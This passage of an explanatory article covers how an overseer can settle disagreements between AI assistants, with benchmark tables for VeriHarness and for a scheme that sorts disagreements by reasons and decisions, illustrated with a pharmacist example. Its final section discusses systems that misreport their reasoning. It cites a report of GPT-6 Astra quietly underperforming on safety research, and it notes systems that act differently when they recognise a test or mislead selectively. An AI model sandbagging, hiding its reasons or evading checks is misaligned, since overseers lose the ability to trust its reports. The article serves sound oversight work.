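3. A fresh copy of the model reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it to 120 million euros.

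The best check is the one with the largest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the check

Suppose the pharmacist thinks yes and no are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking another assistant that is right 75% of the time would remove about 0.19 bits, while consulting a source that is right 99% of the time would remove about 0.92. Rereading a page that both assistants interpret the same way would remove almost nothing. VeriHarness doesn't calculate these figures but relies on the model's judgment of which check would be most informative.

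The researchers tested it on five sets of long office and programming tasks. These are average scores:

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **One attempt** | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| **Majority vote among ten** | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| **Same tools, without the procedure** | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| **VeriHarness, choosing an attempt** | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| **VeriHarness, choosing and correcting** | 53.4 | 56.1 |
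| **Best of the ten, chosen by the grader** | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Checking the evidence worked better than voting, but it still fell well short of the best available attempt. Voting helped little because the most common answer was often wrong. On one set of professional tasks, when Claude's attempts disagreed on a point, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. When all ten attempts agreed, they were wrong 34% of the time.

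The challenger missed many of those shared errors. In about 70% of the ones it missed, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result and overlooked a mistake in a later step. The tests also compared attempts by a single model that had the relevant files, so they don't show how well the method would settle a dispute between two companies' assistants when the deciding document is missing.

### Sorting disagreements by their reasons

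Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose choosing the response according to whether the systems' reasons are similar and whether their decisions agree. They tried the sorting on 600 online comments, which five copies of one model judged from different perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The last column shows how much people had disagreed about the same comments, on a scale from 0 to 1:

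| Reasons | Decisions | Proposed response | Comments | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Different** | Agree | Accept, and keep the different reasons | 118 | 0.35 |
| **Similar** | Agree | Accept | 24 | 0.64 |
| **Different** | Conflict | Get more context | 382 | 0.75 |
| **Similar** | Conflict | Send to a person | 76 | 0.78 |

Other rules can override these responses. A high-risk case goes to a person even if the systems agree, and a low-risk case may not be worth a human review.

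The last row is based on the idea that systems which describe a case the same way but decide it differently probably weigh values differently. In the pharmacist's case, if A and B both cite the recall of ten batches but disagree on whether the tablet counts as withdrawn, another search is unlikely to help, and the pharmacist should define "withdrawn".

The evidence for treating the two kinds of conflict differently is thin, since human disagreement was 0.75 in one and 0.78 in the other. The clear gap is between agreement and conflict, which an overseer could also distinguish with a simple vote. When Wawer and Chudziak used the categories to predict which comments people disagreed about most, 40% of their picks were correct, compared with 35% using only the difference in reasons and 33% choosing at random. They didn't report a comparison with votes alone, so we can't tell from this test how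 much the reasons add. They call the check preliminary and note that it covers one subject and relies on a crude software measure of how similar the reasons are.

### When to skip the diagnosis

Finding the cause is often more work than checking the answer. To continue the invented example, suppose A relies on an outdated page for 20% of all questions. Its overall accuracy of 80% then means that it is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Outdated pages would be involved in about 26 of every 100 disagreements with B. A pharmacist who detected them could trust B in those cases and A in the others:

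| Policy | Right answers per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|
| **Always trust A** | 63 |
| **Find the cause, then choose** | 74 |
| **Check a source that is always right** | 100 |

Diagnosis is therefore the better choice only if the effort it saves over the direct check outweighs about 26% of the harm from a wrong answer. It almost certainly doesn't for the tablet, because searching the regulator's website takes a couple of minutes, while a swap experiment takes dozens of requests.

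Direct checks are not always easy. One genuine notice can confirm that a regulator has withdrawn a tablet, but confirming that it hasn't requires a complete and current list. Checking a long report may mean tracing hundreds of figures. At list prices, VeriHarness cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude just to choose among the attempts, and correcting the chosen one cost about three times as much. Producing the attempts was more expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 of them, or roughly $40 for each set of ten. Spending that much could be worthwhile for a report that would take an accountant a day to check, but not for a single fact.

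Diagnosis is more valuable when the same fault will recur. Looking up one tablet corrects only one answer, but discovering that A's search service is a month behind gives the pharmacist reason to distrust A on every recent withdrawal and gives the provider a fault to fix.

### If a system misreports its reasons

Some of these methods rely on a system's own account of how it reached its answer. If that account is false, an overseer who compares the stated reasons can misclassify the disagreement, and the cited pages may not have affected the answer. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so.

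An overseer can change the input and compare the answers without relying on the system to explain itself honestly. If B claims to rely on the notice but gives the same answer without it, the pharmacist has reason to doubt that claim. These tests can fail if a system recognises them and behaves differently, so they should look like ordinary questions.

A good track record is also less reassuring if a system might mislead selectively. A hundred correct answers about withdrawn tablets are weak evidence that it will be honest on a question where its training gives it a reason to mislead. The record should include questions where it has a similar reason, such as ones where the honest answer would embarrass the developer.

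Evidence that the overseer can check independently is useful even when its source is untrustworthy. If A provides a link to the withdrawal notice, the pharmacist can find the same notice through the regulator's search page and decide without relying on either assistant.
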